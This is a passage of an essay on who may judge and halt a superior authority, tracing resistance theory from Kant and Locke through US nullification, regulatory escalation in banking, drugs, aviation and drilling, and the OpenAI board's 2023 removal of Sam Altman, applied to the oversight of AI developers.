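In *The Science of Right* (1797), Kant argues that a legal right to resist the supreme authority contradicts itself. A people could have this right only if a public law granted it, but a supreme legislature that passed such a law would no longer be supreme, because the law would make the people sovereign over the body to which they are subject. Kant also denies that a constitution can appoint an officer to restrain the supreme authority, as Althusius wanted his ephors to do. The officer would need at least as much power as that authority and would have to judge when it had done wrong, which would make him the supreme authority.

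Kant had already addressed a more moderate view in a 1793 essay. The jurist Gottfried Achenwall allowed a people to resist when tolerating an unjust ruler was more dangerous than taking up arms. Kant replies that the ruler can plead necessity too, by saying that the people's obstinacy forced him to be harsh, and that each side would be judging its own case. He also suspects that people judge revolutions by their results. If the Swiss, Dutch and British risings had failed, readers of history would think their leaders were criminals who got what they deserved.

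Kant concludes that subjects may complain but must bear even an unbearable abuse of the supreme legislative power. He is much less protective of the executive. The legislature may depose the head of the executive but may not punish him. A parliament may also offer "negative resistance" by refusing what ministers ask for, and Kant takes a parliament that never refuses as a sure sign of corruption. Guyer (2012) sees this as the main difference from Hobbes, because Kant's separation of legislature, executive and judiciary allows a people represented in parliament to have real rights against the executive. Kant did not expect too much of parliaments, however, noting that deputies who want army or navy posts for themselves and their families are always ready to do what a minister wants.

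His contradiction therefore arises only at the very top of a state. Anyone lower down can have a lawful judge.

### Locke's reply

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argues that people need government because they judge badly in their own cases. But an absolute monarch is also a man judging in his own case, with a multitude under his command, so Locke doubts that he improves matters. The passage appears in Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Founding Documents*.

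Locke argues in the *Second Treatise, Chapters 16–19* (Teaching American History) that an official who exceeds his legal power stops being a magistrate in that act. If an officer has a warrant to arrest a man in the street but breaks into the man's house to do it, the man may resist him as he would a robber. Locke sees no reason why this should apply to constables but not to kings.

Force is lawful only where the law cannot provide a remedy. A traveller may kill a highwayman who demands his purse at sword-point, even if it holds less than a shilling, but he may not even hurt a man who refuses to return £100 the traveller left with him. A court can order the money returned, but the traveller has no time to go to court while the sword is at his chest, and no court can restore his life.

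Locke then asks who should judge whether a ruler has betrayed his trust. He answers that the people should, because whoever appoints a trustee may decide whether he has kept the trust. He does not expect them to rebel often, because they put up with great mistakes and many bad laws, and are no more likely to rise up for one injured man than for a madman. He thinks they rebel only after "a long train of abuses" that all tend the same way. Locke compares them to passengers whose captain keeps steering for Algiers. Wind and leaks may force him off that course for a while, but when he returns to it every time, they can tell where he is taking them. Locke also says people may act before they lose their liberty, since telling them to wait until afterward would be mockery rather than relief.

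This answers the fear of constant revolt well, but it does not answer Hobbes well. Locke gives the people no procedure for reaching a verdict. If the ruler rejects their judgement, they can only appeal to heaven, by which Locke means war, and the injured party "must judge for himself" when to do so, as Hobbes had predicted. Relying on a patient majority also does little for a small or unpopular group. Locke grants that a few oppressed people have a right to defend themselves, but says they would be sure to perish if they tried.

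### Resistance as procedure

The framers of the United States Constitution tried to settle who would judge the executive before any dispute arose. On 20 July 1787, according to the National Park Service's *Constitutional Convention, July 20*, Charles Pinckney and Gouverneur Morris moved to exempt the head of the executive from impeachment, arguing that impeachment would make him less independent of the legislature. Teaching American History's *Friday, July 20, Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787* records Benjamin Franklin's reply that before impeachment, people had dealt with an obnoxious chief magistrate by assassinating him, which took away both his life and his chance to clear his name. Franklin therefore thought the clause favoured the executive. Morris changed his mind during the debate, remarking that this magistrate was not the king but the prime minister, and that the people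 were the king. Bodin could have accepted that reasoning, since it allows a ruler to be judged only if he is not sovereign.

In the final text the House of Representatives brings the charge and the Senate tries it. The Senate can only remove the offender and bar him from future office, and any further punishment is left to the ordinary courts. Two-thirds of the senators present must vote to convict, and the Senate has never convicted a president. The high threshold protects a president from a bare partisan majority, but it also protects a guilty president whose party is loyal.

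Judicial review provides a judge for narrower disputes. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803) the Supreme Court held that courts must disregard a statute that conflicts with the Constitution. Alexander Hamilton had argued in *Federalist* 78 that the judiciary was the least dangerous branch because it controls neither the army nor the treasury and has only its judgement. This partly answers Hobbes's regress, because a body can have the final say on what the law means without commanding an army. Its weakness is that those who do command the army have to comply, though they often have. When the Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills, he ordered their return the same day.

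James Madison wrote in *Federalist 51* (1788) that each department must have the "constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others, because he did not want to rely on good character. He added that judges whose salaries depended on the legislature's favour would be independent in name only.

West Germany allowed some resistance outside legal procedure. In 1968, when parliament added emergency powers to the Basic Law, its constitution, it also added article 20(4), which gives all Germans the right to resist anyone who seeks to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available. The Federal Constitutional Court had set out similar conditions in 1956, when it banned the Communist Party. Resistance could only preserve or restore the legal order, the wrong had to be obvious, and legal remedies had to be very unlikely to help. Most of this resembles the Magdeburg pastors'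 view of resistance, but the article extends the right to every citizen, not only to office-holders.

The article partly avoids Kant's contradiction, because it protects the constitution against any attacker without placing the people above the constitution. But it does not specify who judges at the time of action. The article applies only when a citizen has no other remedy, such as a working court. He must therefore decide alone, and will learn whether he was right only if the constitutional order survives.

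### States that judged for themselves

American states came closest to reviving the lesser magistrate. In *Federalist No. 46* (1788), Madison wrote that if a federal measure was unwarranted, a state's people could refuse to co-operate with federal officers, its governor could express disapproval, and its legislature could obstruct the measure. If several neighbouring states acted together, the federal government would hardly want to face them. In the extreme case, he expected a federal army of at most thirty thousand to face nearly half a million militiamen. Madison admitted that states might obstruct a justified measure too. He relied on the people as the common superior of both governments, but did not explain what should happen when the people of one state disagreed with the people of the rest.

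The Sedition Act of 1798 made it a crime to publish false and malicious criticism of the government, and federal prosecutors used it against opposition newspapers. Thomas Jefferson and James Madison secretly drafted protests, which the legislatures of Kentucky and Virginia adopted. Kentucky argued that the states had made the Constitution as a compact and that the federal government could not be the final judge of its own powers, so each state could judge for itself. Virginia declared that when the federal government deliberately and dangerously exceeded its powers, the states were "in duty bound, to interpose".

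Locke made the same objection to absolute monarchs as Kentucky did to the federal government, and it had some force in 1798, when federal judges were enthusiastically enforcing the Act. But Kentucky's remedy had the same fault, because a state that judges for itself is also judging its own case. No other state endorsed the resolutions, and several replied that the decision belonged to the federal courts. Madison explained in 1800 that Virginia had only meant to express an opinion and make people think. The resolutions worked rather well as protest. Jefferson won the presidency, the Act expired in 1801, and he pardoned those convicted under it.

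John C. Calhoun of South Carolina turned the protest into a procedure. In 1828, while he was vice-president, he anonymously drafted an argument against a tariff that hurt the cotton states. He argued that a convention of a state's people could declare a federal law void within its borders, and that the law would stay void there unless three-quarters of the states amended the Constitution to grant the disputed power. Calhoun saw the problem with letting a state judge its own complaint, and his procedure at least gave the final decision to the other states. But it placed a heavy burden on the law's supporters. The Union then had twenty-four states, so any seven could keep the law suspended, however few people lived in them.

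South Carolina tried it in November 1832. Its convention nullified the tariff, forbade appeals to the US Supreme Court over the matter, and required jurors in tariff cases to swear to uphold its ordinance. President Andrew Jackson called this incompatible with the existence of the Union. In March 1833 Congress authorised him to use force and lowered the tariff, and the state withdrew the ordinance. No other state had joined it, and Madison denied that he had ever meant to give a single state such a power. Calhoun had admitted in a private letter of 1830 that the tariff had set off the quarrel but that the underlying cause was the South's fear for slavery.

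Opponents of slavery also used the doctrine. Wisconsin's supreme court declared the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 unconstitutional and freed Sherman Booth, an editor whom federal officers had arrested for helping a man escape from slavery. When the US Supreme Court overruled the state court in 1859, the legislature responded in language taken from the Kentucky Resolutions. The doctrine itself provides no basis for distinguishing Wisconsin's cause from South Carolina's.

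Its worst use came after *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the Supreme Court held racial segregation in public schools unconstitutional. Southern legislatures passed resolutions of "interposition", taking the word from Virginia's protest of 1798, and Alabama's declared the decision null and void. In September 1957 Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of Central High School in Little Rock. A federal court stopped him, a mob gathered at the school, and President Eisenhower sent in paratroopers to escort the students. The school board then asked to postpone desegregation because of the disorder.

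In *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958) the Supreme Court refused to let Little Rock delay desegregation, in an opinion that all nine justices signed. It held that *Brown* bound state officials, who had sworn to support the Constitution, and that the students could not lose their rights because of violence that Governor Faubus's actions had encouraged. Faubus closed the city's high schools for a year anyway. In 1960 the Court adopted a lower court's description of interposition as illegal defiance of constitutional authority.

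Some lawyers think the Court claimed too much in *Cooper* by treating its reading of the Constitution as equal to the Constitution itself. Abraham Lincoln had taken a narrower view after the *Dred Scott* decision of 1857, which denied that Black Americans could be citizens. He accepted the judgement as binding on the parties but said he would work to have it overruled. Even on Lincoln's view, Faubus was wrong, because he was blocking a court's order in the very case the court had decided.

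Faubus nominally met most of the sixteenth-century conditions. He held public office, he claimed to be defending his people against a distant power, and his voters thought the wrong was obvious. But he was harming Black Arkansans, many of whom the state had kept from voting. The resistance writers had assumed that a lesser magistrate stood closer than his superior to the victims of injustice, but in Little Rock, Faubus was the lesser magistrate and was committing the injustice himself.

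### Refusal and obstruction

American law still protects a state that only refuses to help enforce federal law. The distinction goes back to another slavery case, *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842). Pennsylvania had convicted Edward Prigg of kidnapping for carrying a woman, Margaret Morgan, into slavery in Maryland. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the state was punishing what federal law allowed. Justice Joseph Story added that a state could forbid its own magistrates to help slave-catchers, and Massachusetts did so the next year.

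The modern rule forbids the federal government to commandeer the states by making them run its programmes. The Brady Act of 1993 required local police chiefs to check the backgrounds of people buying handguns until a national system was ready. Two sheriffs, Jay Printz of Montana and Richard Mack of Arizona, challenged the requirement, and the Court ruled for them five to four in *Printz v. United States* (1997). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that Congress may not order state officers to administer a federal programme. He argued that keeping two separate governments protects liberty, and that commandeering lets Congress take credit for a measure while local officials bear its costs and the blame for its faults. The dissenters replied that Congress sometimes needs local officers in an emergency, and that the alternative is a larger federal bureaucracy.

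The sheriffs won only the right not to take part. They could not have stopped federal agents from making the same checks, or excused gun dealers from the Act's other rules. In 2019 a federal appeals court applied the same distinction between declining to help and impeding when it let California forbid its police to assist with many federal immigration arrests. The rule also does not protect a state's own regulations, including its AI laws, from a valid federal law that overrides them.

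Refusal can still be powerful, because a government programme that depends on local police may barely function without them. But refusal leaves the superior free to do the work with its own staff and money, which limits the damage if the lower authority is wrong. Obstruction, by contrast, imposes the lower authority's judgement on everybody else.

### A mandate and another judge

A lower authority may decide for itself not to take part in an action, within the limits of its legal duties. To stop someone else from acting, it needs a mandate that its superior did not grant as a favour and cannot withdraw at will. The sheriffs had such a mandate under state law. Faubus also had one as an elected governor, but it did not authorise him to overrule a court. So the lower authority also needs a judge other than itself, whose decision it will obey when it loses.

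Calhoun's followers complained that federal courts belong to one side of the dispute, and they were partly right, since presidents choose federal judges and senators confirm them. But those judges keep their posts for life, and in the steel case and in *Printz* they ruled against the federal government that had appointed them. A judge whom neither side can dismiss will sometimes be wrong or biased, but is still better than letting either side judge itself.

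Sometimes there is no time to go to a judge before acting. Locke's traveller may strike first, because a court could not give him back his life, but afterwards he has to show a court that his life was really in danger. An overseer who halts an AI developer in an emergency is in much the same position. No company is sovereign, so the arguments of Bodin, Hobbes and Kant do not protect it from the state. Their objection does apply to an overseer who halts a company and then refuses to let anyone else review the decision.

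## How regulators learned to escalate against dangerous firms

Regulators of private companies seldom have to argue that they may act, because a statute gives them the power. Deciding how severely and how soon to act is harder. If an agency starts with its harshest measure, it will ruin firms that would have fixed the problem after a letter, but if it only sends letters, a bank may fail before it does anything stronger. Many agencies therefore use an escalation ladder, a known order of measures from mild to severe, in which they take the next step if the last one fails. Beza's example of the son who begs, then reproaches, then threatens his father follows the same pattern.

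### The enforcement pyramid

By the early 1990s most scholars of regulation believed that companies obey the law only under threat of punishment, while most regulators preferred persuasion. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) thought each side was partly right and asked when a regulator should punish and when it should persuade.

Their answer is tit for tat, in which the regulator starts by co-operating, gets tough when the firm cheats, and forgives once the firm reforms. Game theorists had already found that this works well between self-interested players who meet repeatedly. Braithwaite reached the same conclusion from fieldwork in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. Many managers there cared about patients or safety as well as money, and they felt insulted and resisted when inspectors opened with threats. But managers who cared only about money took advantage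 of inspectors who never threatened.

In Ayres and Braithwaite's example, an inspector first tries persuasion, then sends a warning letter. If the firm still does not comply, the agency imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes. It then temporarily closes the plant or suspends the firm's licence, and finally revokes the licence. They draw these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end at the broad base. They add a second pyramid for whole industries, which begins with self-regulation and ends with detailed state rules and automatic punishment.

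Severe powers can matter even if nobody uses them. In a survey of 96 Australian agencies, Braithwaite and his colleagues found a group of agencies that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. The central bank could take over a commercial bank and the broadcasting tribunal could close a station, but both relied mostly on hints. Ayres and Braithwaite call such agencies "benign big guns" and infer that the more severe an agency's last resort, the more it can achieve by talking. However, the survey could not show whether these agencies achieved their goals, and an agency that never uses its powers may be timid.

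A drastic power is much less useful on its own. If a regulator's only sanction is to take a television station off the air, the station knows that this will not happen over a minor breach. The regulator also needs intermediate measures that it could plausibly use. When it uses severe measures, it needs to win, because a defeat in court shows other firms that the threat was weaker than it looked.

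*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) lists several objections to escalating step by step. When the risk is catastrophic, gradual escalation may not be feasible, so the regulator may have to start with some of its most severe measures. De-escalating is difficult because punishment damages the relationship on which persuasion depends. Competition may also influence a firm more than its regulator does, which is a serious problem with AI developers that are racing each other.

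Another risk of co-operation is that officials who work closely with a firm for years may start to see things its way. For this reason, Ayres and Braithwaite want public-interest groups to take part in enforcement. In *Responsive regulation*, a later summary of the theory, Braithwaite argues that without such third parties, money will capture and corrupt regulation.

### When a firm believes the threat

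A simple condition shows why belief matters. Let G be what a firm gains by breaking a rule, q the chance that it will suffer a sanction, and S the cost of that sanction to the firm. A firm that cares only about money complies when

G < qS

The chance q depends on whether the regulator discovers the breach and whether it then acts. Suppose a developer would gain $80 million by releasing a model before finishing the required tests. Losing its licence would cost $3 billion, but the developer puts the chance of that at only 2 per cent. The expected cost is $60 million, so it breaks the rule. If it instead faces a $200 million fine that it considers 50 per cent likely, the expected cost is $100 million and it complies. The fine deters the developer, even though it is much smaller than the loss of the licence, because the developer thinks it is much more likely to be imposed.

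Some gains exceed any available sanction. If an early release is worth billions, a fine of a few million dollars will not prevent it, even if the fine is certain. Ayres and Braithwaite cite work by Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin showing that a firm may also gain more by holding out and bargaining than by complying at once, even when the rule would be worth obeying. Penalties that grow over time remove the advantage of delay.

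Because the firm acts on its own estimates of q and S, regulators can sometimes bluff. The sociologist Keith Hawkins found that British water-pollution inspectors knew the courts imposed trivial fines, so they talked instead about the humiliation of appearing in court. Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that such a bluff would last long in the United States, where companies are quicker to sue.

The condition also leaves out conscience. Chester Bowles, who worked in American price control during the Second World War, estimated that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule and 5 per cent would try to evade it. The other 75 per cent would probably obey, but only if they believed the government would punish the dishonest 5 per cent. Punishment reassures these firms that their competitors will not profit by cheating.

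### Choosing a measure

The overseer has a different calculation to make, because its measures have costs for the public as well as for the firm. Let C be the full cost of a measure, e the share of the harm that it averts, p the chance that the danger is real, and L the loss if nobody acts and the danger is real. The overseer should choose the measure with the lowest value of

C + (1 − e)pL

The first term is the cost of the measure, and the second is the expected harm that remains. In an invented case, a dangerous model could cause a loss of $10 billion. A warning costs $1 million and averts 10 per cent of the harm, a restriction on the model's use costs $50 million and averts 60 per cent, and a halt costs $500 million and averts 95 per cent. The table gives the total expected cost in millions of dollars.

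| Chance the danger is real | No action | Warning | Restriction | Halt | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5 | 5.5 | 52 | 500 | No action |
| 0.5% | 50 | 46 | 70 | 503 | Warning |
| 5% | 500 | 451 | 250 | 525 | Restriction |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,801 | 850 | 600 | Halt |

A stronger measure becomes worthwhile when p exceeds its extra cost divided by the extra loss it would avert if the danger were real. A warning is better than inaction when p is above 1/1,000 (0.1 per cent), a restriction is better than a warning above 49/5,000 (about 1 per cent), and a halt is better than a restriction above 450/3,500 (about 13 per cent). An overseer can therefore be justified in halting a developer even when the danger is probably not real.

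The formula also shows where on the ladder to start. When the chance of disaster is 20 per cent, a warning is the wrong first measure, a result that illustrates Baldwin and Black's objection. Starting low makes sense when p is small or when the overseer can still step in after a warning fails. If the firm ignores the warning, the overseer should expect less from a second one and lower its estimate of e for mild measures.

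Irreversible harm usually makes L larger. If L is $100 billion instead of $10 billion, every switch point falls to a tenth of its former value, and a halt becomes the best choice at about 1.3 per cent. Irreversibility also favours halting early because an overseer can lift a halt that proves unnecessary, but cannot recall a stolen model or revive the dead. This reason is weaker if the halt itself does permanent damage, for example by ending a developer's lead.

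Doubt about p is a better argument for a short pause than for either a long halt or inaction. Suppose the overseer thinks that the true figure is equally likely to be 1 or 25 per cent. If it must decide once and for all, only the average of 13 per cent matters, and a halt would cost $565 million against $570 million for a restriction. But if a short pause for testing would reveal the true figure, the overseer could impose a restriction in the first case and a halt in the second, at an average cost of about $358 million. A pause that prevents harm while it lasts is then worth up to about $207 million, the difference between that average and the cost of halting immediately.

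Uncertainty about L, the possible loss, is easier to abuse. If an overseer puts the loss at $1 trillion, a halt becomes the best choice at a probability of only 0.13 per cent, while a developer can reach the opposite result by assuming a small loss. The formula's result is only as reliable as the evidence for the numbers, so someone other than the overseer and the developer should be able to check them.

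### Banks and the duty to act

In the 1980s, American bank regulators were largely free to choose what measures to take against banks, and they often chose mild ones. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 72 cases in *Bank Supervision* (1991) and concluded that regulators should have used stronger measures in 37 of them. In those 37, the banks had failed to correct underlying problems they knew about or had repeatedly broken the rules.

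Congress responded the same year with prompt corrective action, which limits the regulators' discretion as well as the banks'. The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *12 U.S.C. § 1831o*, requires agencies to resolve banks' problems at the least possible long-term loss to the fund that insures deposits. The main trigger is a bank's capital, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer. The table gives two of the main capital ratios as they stood in 2011. A bank that fails either test drops to the lower category.

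| Category | Capital as share of risk-weighted assets | Core capital as share of total assets | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | No required action |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Stricter measures, such as dismissing managers |
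| Critically undercapitalised | A separate test applies: tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | Closure, generally within 90 days |

At the last stage, the agencies normally place the bank in receivership, in which the deposit insurer takes control and sells or winds up the business. The deadline prevents officials from waiting indefinitely for a recovery and gives possible buyers time to inspect the bank. The insurer's staff told GAO that having this time leads to higher bids.

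The procedure did little to limit losses in its first major test. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) followed 569 banks that fell into the three lowest categories between 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, all at a loss to the insurance fund. The median loss was 27.7 per cent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 per cent for 25 banks that failed without going through the procedure. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO found that losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower with the procedure, but the difference was not statistically significant.

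This was a weak test because the comparison group was small and the period included an exceptionally severe financial crisis. It also left out failures that banks avoided by holding extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds. Regulators considered this extra capital a benefit, and said the rules also helped state officials close banks despite pressure to leave them open.

The more serious fault was that the trigger depended on capital, and loans go bad before a bank records the losses in its capital. By the end of 2007, non-performing loans had reached 3.2 per cent of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1 per cent at similar healthy banks. Regulators had put more than 80 per cent of a group of 252 failed banks on watch lists, at a median of 631 days before failure. In many cases they then took no enforcement action, or acted only in the final days. GAO recommended additional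 triggers, but warned that a sensitive trigger would burden some healthy banks and a less sensitive one would miss some failing ones.

Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023. Both had strong capital measures in 2022, so the mandatory steps for banks with low capital did not apply. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that supervisors had identified numerous concerns as early as 2018 but issued no enforcement actions. The Federal Reserve's procedures for escalating concerns were often unclear, which may have delayed escalation. According to GAO, the two failures may cost the deposit insurance fund about $22.5 billion.

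The Federal Reserve agreed to clarify its procedures but had not done so by November 2024, and Congress had not required other triggers by February 2026. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog agency suggests changes to FDIC supervision, HUD disaster recovery* (2026) reports another recommendation, that the FDIC rotate the officials in charge of supervising each bank so that decisions to escalate are independent and based on evidence.

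Banking is an attractive model for people who want a supervisor for AI, though Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that bank supervision began by agreement and only later became binding by statute. Anyone who copies it will have to find a measure that triggers intervention early. A count of serious AI accidents would show trouble late, as bank capital does, because it would rise only after the harm had begun.

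### Clinical holds

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can act before any harm has occurred. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first submit its evidence and its plan for the trial. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, which it may also impose on a trial already under way.

The FDA can put a trial on hold without proving that the drug is dangerous. It can do so if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the investigators are unqualified, or if the company has not supplied enough information to judge the risk. It can also put a later trial on hold if the design could not answer the question the company wants to study. The hold can cover all of the work or only part of it, such as the higher doses.

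FDA officials normally try to settle the problem with the company before imposing a hold, unless patients face immediate and serious danger. They can impose the hold by telephone but must explain it in writing within 30 days. The company must stop recruiting, and patients already taking the drug must stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. Once the company has answered every point, the FDA has 30 days to reply. The trial may restart only when the FDA agrees, and the company can appeal to more senior officials.

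Even careful regulators may disagree about when to restart a paused trial. In September 2020 AstraZeneca paused its COVID-19 vaccine trials after a British volunteer developed neurological symptoms. The British trial resumed within a week, while the FDA held the American one until 23 October. A longer hold protects volunteers more, but it also delays the vaccine for everyone who might benefit from it.

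### Grounding the 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Software meant to stop the nose from rising too far had repeatedly pushed it down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued revised instructions for pilots and left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on the software. In December the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that without a fix the fleet might have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

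The FAA evidently expected the new instructions to prevent most of the danger until the fix was ready. On 10 March 2019 a second aircraft crashed, this time in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day and Europe the day after. The FAA was the last of the main aviation regulators to ground it, on 13 March, citing evidence from the crash site and satellite data that suggested a link between the accidents.

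Perez describes the FAA's order as a pure example of an emergency halt. It took effect at once, without a court's approval or a finding about the cause, and covered American operators and all flights in American airspace. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. This exception mattered because grounding them in mid-flight would have been more dangerous than the fault.

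The grounding lasted twenty months. Before each aircraft could carry passengers again, its operator had to install new software, change some wiring, test the sensors and make a check flight, and pilots needed new training. The FAA had not set a return date or made the return depend on the end of the accident investigations. Similarly, after two batteries failed on Boeing 787s in 2013, it required airlines to modify the battery system before flying the aircraft again. In both cases the conditions for resuming flights addressed the danger itself, so the manufacturer could shorten the halt only by removing that danger.

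### Acting first and hearing later

The US Constitution forbids the government to take property without due process of law, which usually means a hearing beforehand. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court explained when that hearing can wait. City inspectors had decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a company's warehouse were rotten and told the company to hand them over to be destroyed. When the company refused, the city blocked deliveries to and from the warehouse. The company argued that the poultry could stay in storage until a court had heard both sides.

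The Court ruled for the city, holding that legislators could reasonably let officials destroy unfit food before a hearing, since someone might eat it in the meantime. But the owner could sue afterwards, and the officials would then have to prove that the food had been bad, which their own earlier finding would not settle. Their position is similar to that of Locke's traveller, who must justify himself after striking first.

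*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) set a more general test. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after a review on paper and wanted a hearing before the payments stopped. The Court considered how much he stood to lose, how likely a mistake was and how much further safeguards would help prevent one, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. It ruled against him, partly because he could have a full hearing later and recover the missed payments if he won.

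A developer facing a halt would have a lot to lose, and the risk of a mistake would be high if officials relied on secret or disputed technical evidence. The government's interest in speed could still outweigh both concerns if the danger were urgent. Even then, an hour's call with the developer's engineers might prevent an obvious error with little delay. The case for postponing a hearing weakens as the halt continues.

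In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court allowed regulators to suspend an indicted bank president without a prior hearing, under a law that gave them up to 90 days after he requested a hearing to reach a decision. A grand jury had already found grounds for the charges, which gave some assurance that the suspension was not arbitrary. An order halting an AI developer might have no such independent finding behind it. The developer may also need a quick hearing more than the poultry company did, because damages can make up for 47 barrels of chicken more easily than for a lost lead over competitors, and the federal government is immune from many claims for damages.

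Rules that require approval in advance raise fewer legal difficulties, because a developer that has never had permission to release a model has less to lose legally than one whose running service the government shuts down. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider the due process risks of such rules for AI negligible, but advise lawmakers to state clearly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

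### Credit Suisse

The Swiss regulator, FINMA, used most of its enforcement measures against Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, but not the most severe. In 2021 the bank lost about $5.5 billion on a single client, the investment firm Archegos, and froze $10 billion of customers' investments linked to the failed lender Greensill. By its own count, FINMA made 108 on-site reviews between 2018 and 2022 and found 382 points that needed action. It reprimanded the bank, brought enforcement proceedings and required extra capital.

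FINMA could not impose fines, so it lacked one of the usual middle steps. Its last step was a forced restructuring, in which it could wipe out the shareholders, convert tens of billions of francs of bonds into new capital and replace the management. Regulators around the world had spent years preparing this procedure for banks too large to close in the ordinary way, and FINMA had a plan ready.

When customers rushed to withdraw their money from Credit Suisse in March 2023, the Swiss authorities did not restructure the bank. On 19 March they arranged for its rival UBS to buy it for 3 billion francs, with a government guarantee against part of any losses. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said that a restructuring would probably have set off an international financial crisis.

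She may have been right. Depositors kept their money, and UBS gave up the guarantee within months without drawing on it. But the decision made the same threat less believable for the next large bank, and it left Switzerland with a single giant bank that would be even harder to restructure. As part of the rescue, FINMA canceled about 16 billion francs of special bonds. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that it had lacked a legal basis for doing so, and FINMA appealed. The case suggests that regulators may be too afraid to use an untested power, and may improvise a substitute that turns out to be unlawful.

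### The drilling moratorium

The opposite failure followed the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in April 2010, which killed eleven workers and caused a vast spill in the Gulf of Mexico. In May the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling there. Companies that supplied the rigs sued, and in June a federal judge blocked the order. Perez quotes the judge calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". The judge objected that the Department had assumed every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that exploded. Experts the Department had consulted also complained that its report wrongly implied they supported the halt.

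The Department withdrew the order and issued much the same one in July. It ended this second moratorium in October 2010, but drilling had hardly restarted, even though the suppliers had won in court. The judge held the Department in contempt for the second order. An appeals court overturned that finding in 2013 because the injunction had covered only the first order and did not bar the Department from issuing another.

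The number of jobs lost is disputed. The government estimated in 2010 that 8,000 to 12,000 jobs would disappear temporarily, but a later study that Perez cites put the losses at roughly 60,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast. Some of the damage outlasted the halt, as rigs left for other waters and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

The judge had good reason to ask for evidence about individual rigs. Halting a safe rig costs money and prevents no accident, and the Department could have let rigs return one by one as they passed inspection. But the Department also had an argument for a general halt that applied even if every rig was safe to the same standard as before. The ships and equipment needed to contain a second spill were already in use on the first, so a blowout anywhere in the Gulf would have done more damage than usual. The Department explained this argument more fully in July, when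 it had already lost the first order and was defending a second.

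## Boards, trusts and staff inside AI companies, 2015–2026

No agency supervised AI developers in 2015, when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI, so the founders tried to build a check into the organisation. They made it a non-profit whose directors owed their duty to its mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. Research soon cost more than donors would give. In 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investors' money, capped their profits, and left the non-profit's board in control. The board could dismiss the chief executive, and investors had no vote in that decision.

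### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Altman and Brockman held the other two seats. The four directors announced that Altman had not been consistently candid with the board and that this had made it harder for the board to do its job, but they gave no examples.

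Fuller reasons for Altman's firing in November 2023 came out later, and most of the staff knew none of them at the time. Toner said in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another.

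Brockman resigned within hours. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take the jobs unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had changed his mind, signed it too. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes Altman's return after five days to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff who held valuable shares. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board.

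Hardly anyone disputed the OpenAI board's legal right to dismiss Altman. But dismissing a chief executive works only if the staff will take orders from someone else, and OpenAI's staff had strong reasons not to. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have fallen through if the company collapsed. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have continued much the same work there, outside the non-profit's control. Even if the directors were right about Altman, they risked losing the company's staff without reducing AI development.

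The directors also gave no public answer to employees who wanted to know what Altman had done. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed as interim chief executive, said it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. People who might have backed the board on safety grounds therefore had little reason to.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the episode, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. They attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They also found that the directors had rushed, without warning the main parties, making a full inquiry or letting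 Altman respond.

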